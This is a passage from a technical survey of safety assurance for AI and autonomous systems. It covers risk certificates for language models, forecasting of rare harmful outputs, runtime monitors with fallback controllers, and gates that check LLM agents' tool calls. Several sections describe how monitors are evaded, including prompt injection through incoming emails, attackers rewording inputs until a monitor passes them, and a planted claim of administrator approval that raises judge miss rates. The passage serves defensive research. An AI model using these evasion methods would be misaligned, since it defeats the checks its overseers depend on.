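A statistical certificate covers many prompts by sampling them. The validator draws prompts at random from a stated distribution, classifies each one, and computes a confidence interval for the share that is risky, usually the Clopper–Pearson interval. At 95% confidence, the lower end is the share at which a sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing at least as many risky prompts as were observed. The upper end is the share at which it would have a 2.5% chance of containing at most that many.

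Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the model violates the property more than 10% of the time. For Qwen3-4B on the toxicity task, BEAVER classified 54 of 300 prompts as risky and 142 as safe, and left 104 undecided. The 54 risky prompts support a claim that at least 14% of the distribution is risky. The upper limit, which has to count the undecided prompts as risky too, is about 58%. A certificate that reported only the 14% would make the evidence look much more precise than it is.

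At least 42% of the prompts in the email-address test were risky for every model. The certified minimum in the code test was 27%, rising to 46% for Llama-3.3-70B. The 10% threshold is suitable for exposing dangerous models but far too lenient for approving one, because an assistant that revealed an address in one answer out of twelve would count as safe.

The certificate assumes that the prompts are drawn independently from the distribution it describes. Here, each prompt combined one of at most 50 base requests with one of 100 to 200 adversarial instructions from a fixed collection, so the result covers attacks in that collection but not new attacks or new requests. A firm could instead sample prompts from its assistant's real workload. The certificate would then cover ordinary use, but the sample would contain few attacks.

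### Forecasting from a small sample to deployment

The model may answer billions of prompts in use, while the developer can test only thousands. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the worst prompts in a large deployment from the worst in a small test. For each test prompt, they measure the probability that it elicits the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. Their central assumption, which comes from the statistics of extreme values, is that for large n

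log(−log Q(n)) = c − k log n,

where c and k are constants fitted to the ten worst test prompts.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 elicits the behaviour with a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 with a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Extrapolating means assuming that it shrinks by another third with every further factor of ten, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst prompt in 100,000 would then elicit the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. If the exponent actually shrinks by a quarter at each further step, the figure is 0.6%, so a small error in the fitted slope makes the forecast about three times too high.

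Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the corresponding base models, using requests for instructions about 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the result for the worst prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A third of the forecasts were too low, which is dangerous because it makes a model look safer than it is.

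To save computing time, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, not of harmful instructions in general. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. Its predictions of whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time were 75% accurate.

Small risks also add up across prompts, as they do across steps, so the overall danger can be high without any especially bad prompt.

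The forecasts assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, so they don't cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers. Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates to remove the need for a fixed sentence, and also reported accurate worst-case predictions. But they split 7,725 reworded requests at random, so most of the "unseen" requests closely resembled requests in the test set. The unseen set was also little more than twice the size of the test set, compared with up to several hundred times in the earlier study.

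### Rare outputs of small networks

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler problem for the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit: how often a random input makes a small transformer choose one particular next token. Some of their methods searched for inputs that produce the token. Another split each input's internal activations into two parts and recombined the parts across inputs, which turns 10,000 real cases into 100 million artificial ones. The search methods had lower average errors, but only after an adjustment that used the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice.

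In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested the same methods without that adjustment on transformers with one, two and four layers, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The searches often found no suitable input and gave an estimate of zero, while recombination tended to overestimate the probability of the rarest events. Their own method estimates the probability in stages. If one in ten of the remaining cases passes each of nine successive thresholds, the final event has a probability of 10⁻⁹, although no single stage is rare. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombination but more scattered. A validator more concerned about underestimates than false alarms might still prefer recombination.

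The Alignment Research Center has since tried to avoid sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculated how each layer changes the average, spread and shape of the distribution of activations. With about as much computation as 5,700 samples would take, they estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Ordinary sampling with that much computation would usually find no such event. However, the networks were untrained, with random weights, and the inputs followed a bell curve. Training gives weights a structure that the method doesn't yet handle, so there is no comparable result for a working language model.

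### Proofs from a model's internal mechanism

A claim about every prompt requires an argument that covers untested prompts. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, might supply one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this approach on one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers.

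With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the model on all of them gives its exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with the length of the list. If researchers know that the model finds the largest number by giving it the most attention and then copies it, a proof can check the model's attention on each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers, check the copying separately, and bound the worst case when the two are combined. This takes far less computation but gives a lower bound on accuracy that may be well below the true figure. Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the model allows a shorter proof, and that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound.

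The main obstacle to a proof is called compounding structureless errors. An explanation describes most of what a weight matrix does and leaves a small remainder with no obvious pattern. Suppose 100 such remainders each shift the output by up to 0.01. If their signs are random, they largely cancel, and the total is usually around 0.1. A proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a total of 1. If the correct answer leads the alternatives by 0.5, the model is nearly always right but the proof fails. A larger model has many more remainders to add up.

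Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour, which would make larger models easier to handle but give up the certainty of a proof. They also failed to shorten the copying part of the argument much. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to test any explanation of a model's mechanism and cites two later papers that use them. But nobody appears to have published such a proof for a language model in general use.

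Even a successful proof may not rule out attacks. If it shows that a model is right on at least 95% of all inputs, the model may still fail on up to 5% of them, and an attacker can choose those inputs.

### Prompts chosen by an attacker

The methods differ greatly in the size of model they have handled and in the prompts they cover:

| Work | Largest model | Property | Attacker's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
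| Wadhwa and colleagues, one prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | Any automatic check of a short answer | Only the prompt examined |
| Wadhwa and colleagues, many prompts | Llama-3.3-70B | Share of prompts with over 10% violations | A fixed collection |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | Mostly listed terms in an answer | Only the prompt examined |
| Angell and colleagues | Phi-4 | Harm judged by another model | Harmful requests and rewordings, no jailbreaks |
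| Jones and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (size unpublished) | Harmful instructions and choices | Attackers who don't adapt |
| Parulekar and Liu | Four-layer transformer | One particular next token | None |
| Wu and colleagues | Untrained network with four hidden layers | An output above a threshold | None |
| Gross and colleagues | One-layer transformer | Accuracy on a toy task | Every possible input, but some may fail |

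The last column matters most for the email assistant, because the text of each incoming email becomes part of the model's prompt. A stranger can therefore write part of the prompt without access to the assistant. If the thief's first invoice fails, he can reword it and try again, and he needs only one version that works.

The validator also cannot expect to prove that the model will never write a forbidden sentence. The standard formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so every sentence has some chance of appearing after any prompt. A proof for all prompts would have to show that this chance is always small enough, or rely on software outside the model that blocks the sentence before anyone receives it.

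## Monitoring a running system and switching to a fallback

The software around a model can stop a bad payment simply by rejecting it. A taxiing aircraft keeps moving even when the software rejects the model's command, so its engineers also need a fallback, a simpler behaviour they can verify, such as braking in a straight line.

The standard way to arrange this is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. According to *GURU* (2026), engineers have since extended it to aircraft flight control and spacecraft. It has four parts:

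- The advanced controller runs the system in normal use. It may contain neural networks, and nobody has to verify it.
- The fallback controller can keep the system safe from a known set of states.
- The monitor checks several times a second whether the system is about to leave that set.
- The switch passes on the commands of one controller and ignores the other.

Like the proof of the transfer cap, the safety proof uses an invariant: at every check, the fallback could keep the system safe if it took over then. The monitor computes where the system could be at the next check under the advanced controller's worst possible command. If the fallback could keep the system safe from all of those states, the advanced controller stays in charge, and the invariant will hold at the next check. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately, while it can still keep the system safe.

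This argument uses only one fact about the advanced controller, the range of commands it can give. Engineers therefore have to verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback, which can all be small. They can compute reachable sets for the fallback. The camera network can be any size, and retraining it doesn't affect the proof. In *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), Collins Aerospace accepts that the learned part may still behave unexpectedly and relies on the architecture to keep this from affecting safety.

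That works only if several assumptions hold. The sensors must measure the system's state to within a known error, and the monitor can't take the aircraft's position from the camera network it is supposed to check. The brakes must work at least as well as the model assumes. The monitor and switch must always run on time, so the advanced controller must not be able to overload their processor or overwrite their memory. The fallback must also end in a state that stays safe, so stopping the aircraft on an active runway isn't enough.

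### Deriving a switching rule

Suppose a vehicle travels at speed v towards a stationary obstacle, and its fallback brakes with deceleration a. It needs v²/(2a) to stop. If a time τ passes between the measurement and the moment the brakes act, it first travels another vτ. The fallback must therefore start when the distance to the obstacle is no less than

vτ + v²/(2a).

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a = 5 m/s² and τ = 0.3 s, the vehicle travels 6 metres during the delay and 40 metres while braking, or 46 metres in total. The delay must include the time between two checks, because the vehicle may cross the 46-metre line just after one of them.

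The table shows what happens if the fallback starts at 46 metres but one of the assumptions is wrong:

| Actual conditions | Distance needed | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 46 m | 0 |
| Braking at 4.5 m/s² | 50 m | 6.3 m/s |
| Braking at 4 m/s² | 56 m | 8.9 m/s |
| Braking at 2.5 m/s² | 86 m | 14.1 m/s |
| Delay of 0.5 s | 50 m | 6.3 m/s |
| Vehicle accelerates at 3 m/s² during the 0.3 s delay | 50 m | 6.2 m/s |

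If braking is 10% weaker than assumed, the vehicle still has almost a third of its original speed when it reaches the obstacle, because a braking vehicle loses most of its speed in the last few metres. The last row shows why the rule has to allow for the worst command from the advanced controller, which may be accelerating the vehicle when the monitor intervenes.

The engineers could assume the weakest braking they expect, 2.5 m/s² on a wet road, and switch at 86 metres. On a dry road, the fallback would then take control 40 metres earlier than necessary. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe this as the main limit of Simplex, because the advanced controller has only as much freedom as the fallback's certified safe region allows. They use several fallback controllers and construct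 the safe region for the current context during operation. Their design for path-following mobile robots stayed safe when they injected faults, and it protected a robot whose advanced controller had learned by imitation. For the braking vehicle, the same idea would mean switching at 46 metres on dry roads and 86 on wet ones. The proof would then also have to assume that the software reliably recognises a wet road.

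A second rule has to determine when the advanced controller regains control. If it did so as soon as the distance exceeded 46 metres, the vehicle could alternate rapidly between accelerating and braking, which engineers call chattering. Returning control only above a larger distance, such as 60 metres, prevents this.

None of these rules ensures that the vehicle reaches its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing runtime filters mainly check local safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They don't check whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget after carrying out a command.

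### The aviation standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), written mainly for unmanned aircraft, turns the design into requirements. It adds a fifth part, an input manager that checks sensor data before the monitor or the fallback uses them, for example by comparing independent measurements.

The standard distinguishes the bounds the aircraft must never cross from a threshold inside them that activates the fallback. For the taxiing aircraft, the bound could be three metres from the centreline and the threshold two metres. Suppose the aircraft taxis at 10 m/s and the fallback brakes at 2.5 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds. The aircraft then stops within 23 metres. If it points 2 degrees away from the line when it crosses the threshold, it drifts another 0.8 metres and stops inside the bound. At 6 degrees, it drifts 2.4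 metres and stops 4.4 metres from the line. The threshold therefore has to depend on heading and speed, which the standard permits.

ASTM also requires the designer to compute the system's coverage, which is the set of situations in which at least one monitor can detect the problem and at least one fallback can handle it. If the position sensor works only under open sky and the engineers have verified the brakes only on ice-free ground, the coverage is ice-free ground under open sky. The designer has to ensure that nobody relies on the system outside that coverage.

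The standard advises against using runtime assurance to compensate for a badly designed controller. Suppose the fallback fails once in every 1,000 activations. It would then fail once in 10 million hours if the advanced controller needed it every 10,000 hours, but once in 1,000 hours if the controller needed it every hour.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The standard's first example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), contains no learned component. It treats the human pilot as the unverified controller, because a pilot can lose consciousness in a tight turn. It compares the predicted flight path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five g, then returns control once the path is clear.

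Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and claims that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which an F-16 under the pilot's control flies into the ground. Both organisations helped to develop the system. Their counts are strong evidence that the fallback works in real emergencies, but they can't confirm the 98% figure, which also depends on how many crashes the system failed to prevent. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the system performed about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours of early tests. If all of them succeeded, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.19% on the failure rate in conditions like those of the tests.

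The U.S. Air Force also requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Starting the recovery at the last moment avoids taking over from a pilot who is flying low on purpose, but it leaves less margin for errors in the map or navigation data. The Navy is about to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026).

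This record carries over only partly to learned controllers. The wrapper's design does not depend on what it supervises, and the standard's other examples include a machine-learning autopilot and a neural network that adapts an unmanned aircraft's flight control. But the F-16 system avoids terrain, which doesn't move, and engineers can describe its recovery manoeuvre in advance. For many other systems, nobody has a simple formula for the states from which the fallback still works.

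### Verifying a neural certificate during operation

The braking vehicle does have such a formula. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, ignore the delay, and define

B = d − v²/10.

B is negative whenever the vehicle has gone past the obstacle's position. Under full braking at 5 m/s², v²/10 falls exactly as fast as d, so B stays constant. A vehicle that starts braking while B is zero or more therefore stops in time. B is an example of a barrier function, which certifies safety by meeting three conditions:

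1. B is zero or more in every starting state.
2. B is negative in every unsafe state.
3. As long as B is zero or more, the system's motion can reduce it only at a limited rate, which shrinks to nothing as B approaches zero.

For more complicated motion, researchers can train a neural network to serve as B, but they must then verify the conditions at every state. A grid with 100 points in each of six dimensions has 10¹² points to check, while following a single path takes only about a hundred.

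*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) therefore verifies the certificate while the system runs, and only for states the system could soon reach. At each step, the monitor uses the limits on the control commands to compute a region that contains every state the system could reach during a lookahead period. If the region contains an unsafe state, the monitor finds the nearby part of the boundary where B = 0 and checks the certificate there. It splits this part into pieces small enough that each ReLU neuron is either active or inactive throughout a piece. B is then linear within each piece, so the check is quick. If the check fails on any piece, the monitor triggers the fallback. The monitor does not need access to the controller's internals.

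The lookahead must allow for the monitor's own computing time. Suppose the monitor observes the system every ε seconds and the fallback needs h seconds. Computing a result from one observation may take ε seconds, and the next result may take another ε seconds to arrive. The fallback then still needs h seconds, so the monitor must look ahead by 2ε + h seconds. The monitor's guarantee holds only if every check finishes within ε seconds.

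The test case was a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a new command every 0.1 seconds. The table compares full verification with the monitor, with a 20-second lookahead. Where a cell gives two times, the first is for runs without an alarm and the second for runs with one.

| Certificate network | Full verification in advance | Average check per step | Runs with an alarm, out of 323 |
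|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Proved in 50 s | 4.1 ms | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | Proved in 253 s | 8.2 ms | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | No answer after 2 hours | 4.0 and 7.8 ms | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | Refuted in 6 s | 4.4 and 8.9 ms | 181 |

The third row is the most useful, because the monitor found faults in a certificate that the full verifier could neither prove nor refute. But an alarm shows only that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite could reach, which may be a place it would never go. With a lookahead of 4 seconds instead of 20, the certificate in the last row caused alarms in only 5 runs. A longer lookahead gives the fallback more time but also interrupts more runs that might have ended safely.

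Henzinger and colleagues report that checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average across all their experiments, well below the 100 available. But the guarantee depends on the slowest check, and they acknowledge that checks may take longer near the edge of the certified region, where a late alarm is most dangerous. A developer would have to measure the longest check time there before relying on the guarantee.

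### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A barrier function needs a measured position and speed, but a monitor for the aircraft's camera network may have only the picture and the network's estimate, with no correct answer to check the estimate against.

Many monitors therefore check whether the input is unfamiliar. A common method compares the network's internal activations for the new picture with those for its training pictures, and raises an alarm if even the most similar ones differ greatly. Networks can perform much worse on unfamiliar inputs. For example, *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) cites medical networks that detected far fewer polyps when the hospital or the lighting changed.

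But unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs are different sets. The network may have no trouble with its first snowy taxiway if the line is clearly visible, and it may mistake a line of tar for the centreline in perfectly ordinary sunshine. Suppose that 10,000 pictures divide up like this:

| | Estimate correct | Estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar picture | 9,460 | 40 |
| Unfamiliar picture | 440 | 60 |

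A monitor that flags every unfamiliar picture and no familiar ones raises 500 alarms. It still misses 40 of the 100 wrong estimates, and 88% of its alarms are for correct estimates.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues acknowledge that these monitors measure a stand-in for correctness. They suggest testing a monitor by altering pictures and checking whether the monitor flags them as unfamiliar, which is much easier than collecting real errors. The monitor in the example above would get a perfect score on that test.

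The alternative is to monitor the outputs, as the seven-state check does with TaxiNet's estimates. This covers the estimates that matter for safety, however familiar the input image is. *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath, 2024) uses the same approach.

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, monitored a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The detector had to give any pedestrian within 30 metres a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult runs, with rain, glare, fog and partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. In 100 ordinary runs, the monitor raised no false alarms.

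These results are encouraging, but the sample is small. With 2 misses out of 31, the true miss rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence, and the false-alarm rate could be up to 3.6% per run. The test also favours the monitor, because Yang and Wang counted a failure when the detector broke the same rule that the monitor checks. In one of the failures it caught, the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames in the glare of a low sun, and the monitor flagged the loss because the detector had already been tracking that pedestrian. The monitor would have had no such record of someone who first stepped out during the glare.

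In both missed cases, the detector labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled a statue. A simulator can check that rule because it stores the true identity of every object. On a real road, the monitor would need a second source of information to detect that an object labelled a statue is really a person.

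### Calibrating the alarm threshold

Most of these monitors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from past cases, without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution.

Suppose a team has scores for n past violations, where a higher score means more suspicion, and wants to miss at most a fraction α of future violations. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest, computes k = α(n + 1), rounded down, and raises an alarm for any score at or above the k-th lowest. With 999 past violations and an allowed miss rate of 1%, k is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score.

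This works because the next violation, if it comes from the same source as the 999 past ones, is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking by score. The monitor misses it only if its score is below the tenth-lowest past score, which puts it in one of the ten lowest places. The probability of that is 10/1,000, or 1%.

With 99 past violations, k is 1 and the threshold is the lowest score recorded. With fewer than 99, k is 0, and the only rule that guarantees a miss rate of at most 1% is to block everything. With 98 violations, for example, setting the threshold at the lowest score would allow a miss rate of 1/99, slightly over 1%.

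The 1% is an average over all the sets of past violations the team could have collected. Nearly half of all sets of 999 would give a threshold with a true miss rate above 1%, but only about one in 20 would give a threshold with a rate above 1.6%. A team that wants at least 95% confidence that its threshold misses at most 1% of violations should use the fifth-lowest score instead of the tenth-lowest. If it uses the lowest score, it needs at least 299 violations for the same confidence, which matches the 3/n rule.

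The calculation assumes exchangeability, which means that the past violations and the next one would be equally likely to have occurred in any order. This can fail in several ways:

- A shadow that causes the same error in 999 successive pictures provides something closer to one violation than to 999.
- Retraining the camera network can change both the errors and their scores.
- If the team learned of past violations only because an earlier monitor flagged them, its records leave out the ones that are hardest to detect.
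- A thief who keeps rewording an invoice until it passes the monitor is choosing violations with low scores.

Zheng and colleagues propose using failures found in testing to set the thresholds of runtime monitors. This is practical because failures are rare in real use, but a search may find different kinds of failure in different proportions than real use produces. The 1% would then apply to the mix of failures that the search tends to find.

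The guarantee also does not limit false alarms. If most ordinary pictures score higher than the tenth-lowest-scoring violation, the monitor will catch 99% of violations by stopping the aircraft almost all the time.

### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor that catches 95% of violations and flags only 1% of acceptable steps sounds accurate. Suppose that one step in 10,000 is a violation. In a million steps, there are 100 violations, of which the monitor catches 95. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 steps, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

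95/(95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%,

or fewer than 1 in 100.

Improving detection barely helps, because even with a perfect detection rate, only 0.99% of alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500, roughly a hundredth of its present value.

At five pictures a second, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% stops the aircraft about once every 20 seconds. A person who reviews the alarms instead will see about a hundred false ones for each real one and may soon stop looking carefully.

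The monitor could wait for three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce their rate to one in a million, but a patch of glare that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next two as well. Waiting for two more pictures also takes 0.4 seconds. A vehicle at 20 m/s travels 8 metres in that time, so the switching distance grows from 46 to 54 metres.

### When the monitor fails together with the system

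Suppose the camera network causes a dangerous error in one journey out of 1,000, and tests suggest that the monitor misses 1% of errors. Multiplying the two gives one undetected error in 100,000 journeys. This is correct only if the monitor also misses 1% of the errors that the network really makes:

P(undetected error) = P(error) × P(monitor misses it, given that the error occurs).

If the monitor misses 30% of those errors, undetected errors occur in 3 journeys out of 10,000, thirty times as often as the team calculated. The monitor then makes the aircraft about three times safer instead of a hundred times safer. This gap can easily arise if the team measured the 1% on artificially altered pictures, but in real use the network and the monitor rely on the same camera and low sun makes both fail.

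Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with 27 versions of one program shows that separately developed programs can still fail on the same inputs. At least two versions failed on 1,255 of the million inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the failures were independent. The versions all did the same job, so the result applies most directly to a monitor that repeats the network's task. A monitor that measures position by satellite navigation shares fewer causes of failure with a network that relies on pictures.

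*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or sensors, because ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults in learned components. The nuclear industry also relies on diverse designs, according to *GURU*, because a software fault affects every identical copy at once.

The monitor and the system may also share a component that is easy to overlook. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* (2026) describes a Taiwanese F-16 that disappeared at night in January 2026 after its pilot reported a mission computer fault that kept him from seeing his flight path or determining his altitude. The aircraft did not yet have Auto GCAS, but a former F-16 instructor cautioned in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that Auto GCAS takes its data from that same computer, so it could not have acted if the computer had failed.

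A team can measure the dependence directly by collecting the network's real errors and counting how many the monitor misses. If the network makes one error in 1,000 journeys, 100,000 recorded journeys contain about 100 errors. If the monitor missed 30 of them, its true miss rate is between 21% and 40% at 95% confidence, which is enough to reject the assumed 1%. Confirming that the rate is no higher than 1% takes more data. By the 3/n rule, the monitor would have to catch 300 real errors in a row, and collecting that many takes about 300,000 journeys.

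## Checking an agent's actions before they take effect

The assistant that handles email and money needs no equivalent of an aircraft's brakes, because a gate can check each action before it takes effect and block a bad one. For every action that the language model proposes, the gate goes through four steps:

1. It intercepts the tool call before the mail service or the bank receives it.
2. It works out what its recorded state, such as the total paid to each recipient, would become if the action went ahead.
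3. It evaluates the policy on that state.
4. It allows the action, blocks it or replaces it with another, and records what actually happened.

The table shows how a gate processes a short trace. To keep the example small, it uses a cap of £1,000 a day instead of the assistant's £5,000.

| Event | Total if allowed | Decision | Recorded state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Smith Ltd £400 | £400 | Allow | £400 paid |
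| Pay Smith Ltd £500 | £900 | Allow | £900 paid |
| Pay Smith Ltd £200 | £1,100 | Block | £900 paid |
| User revokes access | – | – | £900 paid, access revoked |
| Email Smith Ltd | – | Block | £900 paid, access revoked |

Each transfer is well under £1,000, so a gate that kept no record would allow all three. The gate must add a transfer to the total only when it goes ahead. If the gate added the blocked £200, it would later refuse a £100 transfer that the cap permits.

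The gate could also replace the £200 transfer with one of £100. This stays within the cap, but it leaves an invoice half paid, and the firm's owner may prefer that a person decide. When a gate blocks an action, it normally returns the reason to the model, which can then propose something else.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out the limits of gates, using the example of an assistant with almost the same three policies on personal data, payments and revoked access. To enforce a rule, a gate must never let through a sequence of actions that breaks the rule or interfere with one that obeys it. Without the second condition, a gate that blocks everything would count as a success.

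Ray proves that a gate can meet both conditions only if every violation of the rule shows at a definite point in a finite trace and the gate can represent the facts it needs to recognise that point. If the rule and the gate meet these requirements, enforcement is always possible, provided that the gate gets true answers to any factual questions the rule raises. The cap qualifies because the violation occurs at the transfer that takes the total over the limit, and the gate needs only a running total for each recipient. For the revocation rule, the gate needs to remember only one yes-or-no fact.

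A gate cannot enforce "every payment is eventually confirmed", because this is a liveness property, which no unfinished trace can refute. If the gate allows a payment and the confirmation never comes, the assistant has broken the rule and nobody can undo the payment. If the gate blocks the payment, it may have stopped one that would have been confirmed. Software that holds each payment until someone confirms it would solve the problem, unless the bank confirms payments only after making them. The owner can instead adopt a rule that a gate can enforce, such as "make no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed", which limits the damage to one unconfirmed payment.

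Letting a monitor replace an action does not widen the range of rules it can enforce, according to Ray, although it may save useful work that simply blocking the action would lose.

A firm may also want to check its rules before using them, for example to find out whether a rule can ever block anything. Ray shows that no program can answer this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero. Two such counters can imitate any computer program, so the question becomes as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will stop. Automatic analysis is possible when counters only rise and the rules compare them only with fixed limits. A cap per calendar day meets these conditions. The rolling 24-hour cap does not meet them directly, because its total falls as old transfers drop out. A gate can still enforce the rolling cap, but Ray's guarantee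 of automatic analysis doesn't cover it.

### When the gate relies on a fallible judge

The rule on personal data depends on a classifier or a second language model to judge each email. A stricter threshold lowers the judge's miss rate and raises its false-alarm rate. For any given miss rate, the available information limits how low the false-alarm rate can be, and Ray points out that no combination of judges using the same information can achieve a lower one.

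It might also help to tell the judge model where an instruction came from. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one call followed an instruction from the user and the other followed an instruction in untrusted tool output, such as an incoming email. A judge with 3 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as riskier 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and one with 7 billion parameters did so 97% of the time.

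Misses also accumulate over a task. Suppose that 1% of emails would disclose personal data to the wrong person and that the judge misses 5% of these, independently. Over 200 emails, the probability of at least one disclosure is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.05)²⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Ray had 23 judges score 132 instructions, 35 of them malicious, from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether instructions hidden in emails and other data can take control of an agent. When Ray calibrated the judges to miss at most 5% of malicious instructions, every judge blocked every instruction. This may be due more to the small sample than to the judges. Using half of the malicious instructions for calibration gives at most 18 examples, but the calibration rule for runtime monitors needs at least 19 past violations for a 5% target. With a 10% target, the judge based on Google's Gemma-2-9B blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

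An attacker can make a judge miss more violations by adding text for it to read. When Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action, the miss rate at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested. Calibration on ordinary violations does not protect against this.

### Why recorded traces can mislead

Recordings of an agent running without a gate may not show how well a gate would work, because blocking an action changes what the agent does next. Suppose two assistants behave identically until a gate blocks a transfer of £200. One then reports the problem to its user, while the other tries to send the money to a different account. Recordings without a gate contain no blocked transfers, so they cannot distinguish the two assistants. Ray uses a similar pair to prove that, in general, nobody can work out the best achievable trade-off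 between safety and blocked work from ungated recordings and judges' scores alone.

Ray therefore ran a small agent on AgentDojo again with each gate in place, 949 times per condition:

| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | – | 25.4% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |

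The smaller judge stopped most attacks by stopping most calls of any kind. The larger one interfered much less, but its effect on attacks was too small to rule out chance. In a separate comparison of 389 paired runs, 29 attacks succeeded only without the larger judge's gate, and 22 succeeded only with it. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, but replaying old recordings could not have revealed any of the 22.

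### How the main designs work

AgentSpec, one of the earlier systems, lets developers write rules that name a triggering action and the conditions it must meet. AgentSpec checks those conditions before each action.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks a tool call while the language model is still writing it. Its rules can refer to earlier calls and to the contents of a database. For example, one rule lets an agent open a customer's order only if it has already identified a user and that user owns the order. A solver determines whether adding the proposed call to the trace of earlier calls would break a rule. If so, Agent-C makes the model try again. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can regenerate a single argument, but with a model behind a commercial interface, it has to request the whole call again.

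Both systems check calls with named arguments. An agent that runs shell commands is harder to check, because a one-line command can start a script that reads files and connects to the internet. Sistla and colleagues built Tether for such agents. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records what the command does and holds its network requests at a proxy. Tether applies the changes to the real files if the policy permits everything observed, and discards them otherwise.

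Tether also labels data and tracks the labels from step to step. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows only the first, because the copying gave the file the inventory's label. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them. This assumption causes some false alarms but avoids missing a real transfer.

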